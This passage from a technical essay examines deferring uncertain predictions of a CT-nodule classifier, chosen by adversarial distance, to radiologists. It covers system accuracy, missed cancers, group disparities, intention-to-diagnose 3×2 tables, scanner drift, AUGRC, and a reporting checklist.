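The model's 52% accuracy on the removed images is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, but people may struggle with the same images. If a radiologist who is right on 85% of CT nodules overall is equally accurate on the removed ones, the system reaches 82.0% accuracy. If the radiologist is right on only 60% of the removed nodules, the system reaches 77.0%, and at 50% it does slightly worse than the model alone.

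There is some reason to expect this. Many of the curves that Kindermans and Staats' network misclassified were hard for people too, and Dong and colleagues found that sensitive photographs often looked ambiguous. Some of the CT labels come from radiologists' ratings of suspicion, so a second radiologist who disagrees with an uncertain rating would count as wrong. To measure h, a team could ask radiologists to read a mix of kept and removed images without telling them which were removed.

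The best images to defer are those on which the reader has the largest advantage over the model. Suppose the model is right on 50% of one batch of images and the reader on 55%. On a second batch, the model is right on 70% and the reader on 95%. Sending the reader 100 images from the first batch avoids five errors, and sending 100 from the second avoids 25, although the model is more accurate on the second batch. Adversarial distance doesn't measure the reader's accuracy, so it can't identify the best images to defer by itself.

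The system also takes up readers' time, requiring 200 readings for every 1,000 CT nodules. A reader who is right on 75% of them avoids about 46 errors, or one for every 4.3 readings. At 60% accuracy, it takes about 12 readings to avoid one error. Missing a cancer is usually far worse than spending time on 12 readings, but a department with few radiologists may be able to prevent more harm by using their time elsewhere.

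### Cancers and non-cancers

Accuracy gives the same weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm. An earlier example used an invented set of 858 CT nodules with the study's accuracies. In that example, exclusion raised accuracy but lowered the share of cancers the model detected. The full results are as follows.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts cancer | 244 | 33 |
| Model predicts no cancer | 95 | 313 |
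| Deferred | 90 | 83 |
| Total | 429 | 429 |

Without deferral, the model detects 329 cancers, including 85 of the 90 deferred ones. The system therefore finds more cancers than the model alone only if the reader detects more than 85 of those 90 (94%). Suppose the reader detects 72 of them and correctly clears 62 of the 83 deferred non-cancers. The system is then 80.5% accurate, five points above the model alone, but finds only 316 cancers.

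The classes in the cancer-imaging study were balanced, but most people who attend screening don't have cancer. In a set of 10,000 mammograms with 60 cancers, a model that labels every image clear would be 99.4% accurate. If exclusion removed 2,000 images, including 30 of the cancers, accuracy on the rest would rise to 99.6%, although the model would still detect no cancers.

### Groups of patients

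Exclusion can also help some groups of patients much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, so a network can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. It then tends to fail on patients who have fluid but no drain, some of whom may not have been diagnosed yet. Jones and colleagues strengthened the clue by choosing training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them. Only 5,467 of the 112,100 training images showed fluid without a device.

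They trained ordinary networks, ranked the predictions by confidence and tracked each group's accuracy as they lowered the coverage. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The results for the worst group, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage, were less encouraging:

- On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as coverage fell. Blond men, who make up less than 1% of the training images, tend to be the worst group.
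- On the chest X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, it rose at some coverages and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% between full and half coverage. The second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that keeps the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but chooses which ones to keep without regard to group. The real classifiers did considerably worse on the worst group.

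Excluding low-confidence predictions can lower accuracy on the rest, as a simple model shows. Confidence starts at 0 for a toss-up, and its signed value is positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. In each of two groups, the signed values follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. The first group has a mean of 1, so 84% of its predictions are correct. Keeping only predictions with a confidence of at least 1 raises its accuracy to 96%. The second group has a mean of −0.25, so 40% of its predictions are correct, and the same threshold lowers its accuracy to 32%. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

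They tested another stability score, though not adversarial distance. They ran the network ten times with some units randomly switched off and measured how little the predicted probability varied. The results were similar to those for confidence. Adversarial distance could have the same problem, because a network that relies on chest drains may place an X-ray without one far on the healthy side of its boundary.

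Training can reduce the gap. Jones and colleagues used group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The groups' accuracies became more similar at full coverage, and lowering the coverage then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy. The method requires a group label for each training example, which hospitals may not have recorded.

Such problems are also hard to detect in small groups. If a group makes up a tenth of the 858 CT images, about 69 of its images remain after exclusion. At an error rate of 18.7%, the 95% interval extends about nine percentage points either way.

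### Indeterminate results in diagnostic studies

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem with tests that sometimes give no usable result, such as a CT scan of the heart's arteries that is too blurred to read. If a study leaves out the patients with unreadable scans, the accuracy it reports applies only to readable scans. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, examined an alternative that keeps every patient in the calculation. The usual 2×2 table compares positive and negative results with the presence or absence of disease. The 3×2 table adds a row for unreadable results, like the "deferred" row in the table above. An unreadable scan then counts as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not.

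Schütz's doctoral thesis based on that paper, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013), reports that of 120 eligible studies, 26 studies with 2,298 patients gave enough detail for both kinds of table. Including the unreadable scans lowered the share of diseased patients detected from 98.2% to 92.7%, and the area under the ROC curve from 0.99 to 0.93. The factor by which a positive scan multiplied the odds of disease fell from 9.1 to 4.4.

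The effect can be much larger in a single trial. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, phase II dose-finding study* tested landiolol, a drug that slows the heart, in patients having such scans. In the placebo group, 34 of 58 patients had readable scans, and the scans classified 29 patients correctly, which is 85% of those with readable scans but 50% of all patients. With the higher dose, the scans classified 39 patients correctly, which is 95% of the 41 with readable scans and 74% of all 53. Counting only readable scans reduces the drug's apparent benefit from 24 percentage points to 10.

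Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) argue in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* that counting every unreadable scan as an error makes tests look worse than they are. Leaving out the unreadable scans gives unbiased estimates of both detection and false-alarm rates if, among patients with the disease and separately among those without it, a scan is just as likely to be unreadable whether or not the test would have given the right answer. In simulations with 10% of results missing at random, counting the missing results as errors (the intention-to-diagnose approach) underestimated both the share of diseased patients detected and the share of healthy patients cleared by about 12% of their true values.

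This defence of leaving results out doesn't extend to adversarial exclusion, which is meant to remove the images the model is most likely to get wrong. In the CT data, the model's error rate was much higher on the removed images than on the kept ones, so the missing results were far from random. But counting every removed image as an error is too harsh if someone else reads them. Counting them that way gives the CT system an accuracy of 65%, while a perfect second reader would bring it to 85%. The true figure lies between the two and depends on the reader.

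Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies already cover some of this information. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains a widely used checklist. Researchers use item 15 to report how they handled indeterminate results and item 16 to report how they handled missing data. For some tests, up to 40% of results are indeterminate (EQUATOR Network, *15. Indeterminate results*).

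*Intention-to-diagnose and distinct research foci in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) adds that researchers should distinguish equivocal results from invalid ones. For adversarial distance, an image close to the decision boundary is equivocal, because the model has made a prediction but a small change would flip it. A corrupted file or a crashed attack gives an invalid result. Images that the attack fails to flip within its budget fit neither description, so they need a separate count.

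### A fixed threshold on new data

The share of unusable results can also depend on the equipment. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, a meta-analysis of heart scans, found that most unreadable results came from studies that used older scanners. A threshold for adversarial distance can depend on the equipment just as much, because it applies to pixel values that vary between scanners.

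In the earlier Gaussian example, each scan yields one number, and a threshold of 0.41 removes the 20% of nodules nearest the boundary. Suppose the hospital replaces its scanner but keeps the classifier and the threshold.

| | Accuracy, all nodules | Coverage | Error rate, kept nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scanner | 84.1% | 80% | 9.8% |
| New scanner halves every value | 84.1% | 60% | 5.6% |
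| New scanner doubles every value | 84.1% | 90% | 12.6% |
| New scanner lowers every value by 0.5 | 81.2% | 80% | 13.0% |

Halving the values leaves every prediction unchanged but doubles the number of nodules that the radiologist has to read. Doubling them gives the radiologist fewer nodules to read but lets more errors through. The hospital could detect both changes by tracking coverage, without knowing any diagnoses. But if the new scanner lowers every value by 0.5, coverage stays at 80% while the share of cancers that the model calls benign without deferring them rises from 8% to 18%.

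To detect this, the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses for a random sample of the kept nodules. A sample of about 600 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 9.8% to 13.0%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Kalita and Singh provide some evidence from real images, although they measured stability under mild edits instead of adversarial distance. On the retinal scans mentioned earlier, many wrong predictions were stable, partly because the classes had different proportions in the training and test images. Correcting the networks' probabilities for this mismatch closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and stability. When Kalita and Singh created the same kind of mismatch in a set of ordinary photographs, the gap appeared too. A stability threshold tuned on the old class proportions could therefore keep many more errors than expected.

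### Comparing whole curves

A hospital may need a different coverage from the one in a published study, so a report should give the whole risk–coverage curve.

To summarise the curve in one number, Traub and colleagues count the kept errors as a share of all inputs, as described earlier. For CT, that share is 15.0%. (A patient whose scan the model has just classified still needs the error rate among kept predictions, which is 18.7%.) Averaging the share over all coverages gives the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. For a model with accuracy p,

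AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × p(1 − p) + ½(1 − p)².

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is half the probability that, of two random inputs, either both are misclassified or just one is and it ranks above the correctly classified one. Lower is better.

Two scores on the same network have the same p, so the one with the higher AUROC always has the better AUGRC. This changes one of the earlier comparisons between adversarial distance and confidence. On Yan and Weng's two CIFAR-100 networks, distance had the better AURC, but confidence has a slightly better AUGRC. Multiplied by 1,000, the AUGRC is 31.8 for distance and 31.7 for confidence on the WideResNet, and 52.5 for distance and 51.4 for confidence on the ResNet-110.

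Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets. Using AUGRC instead of AURC changed the three best scores on five of the datasets. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the system with the better AURC had both lower accuracy and lower AUROC. The other system made 446 errors, but a few ranked near the top were enough to make its AURC worse. The images in those few cases were highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may exaggerate the effect of bad labels. Experts could usefully check the labels of the top-ranked errors, with the precautions described earlier.

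### A reporting template

Gogulapati distinguishes three error rates that can appear in the same report: the target, the upper bound calculated from the calibration images, and the rate observed on the test set. If no threshold qualifies, the system keeps no images, so he reports the error rate as undefined rather than zero.

The table lists what a study of exclusion should report, starting with accuracy on the full test set. The right-hand column shows what is known about the CT network.

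| What to report | CT network |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full test set, with a confidence interval and the numbers of images and patients | 75.4%, probably on 858 images; no interval |
| The whole risk–coverage curve, with AUROC and AUGRC | One point: 18.7% errors at 80% coverage |
| The error rate after removing the same share of images at random | 24.6% on average |
| The error rate after removing the same share by lowest softmax confidence | Not reported |
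| The attack, norm and pixel scaling, and whether the attack used true labels or the model's predictions | PGD with the L∞ norm; scaling partly unclear; flips defined by the model's own predictions |
| The threshold, and the data used to choose it | 0.0003, chosen on the test images |
| The target error rate and the upper bound from separate calibration images | None |
| A 3×2 table of positive, negative and deferred results by true class | Not reported |
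| Coverage and accuracy for each relevant group of patients | Not reported |
| Invalid results, and images for which the attack found no flip | Not reported |
| Who handles the removed images, their accuracy on those images and the time they need | A radiologist, as a proposal; no readings |
| The accuracy of the whole system, and the share of cancers it detects | Not measured |
| How the hospital will check coverage and errors after deployment | Not discussed |
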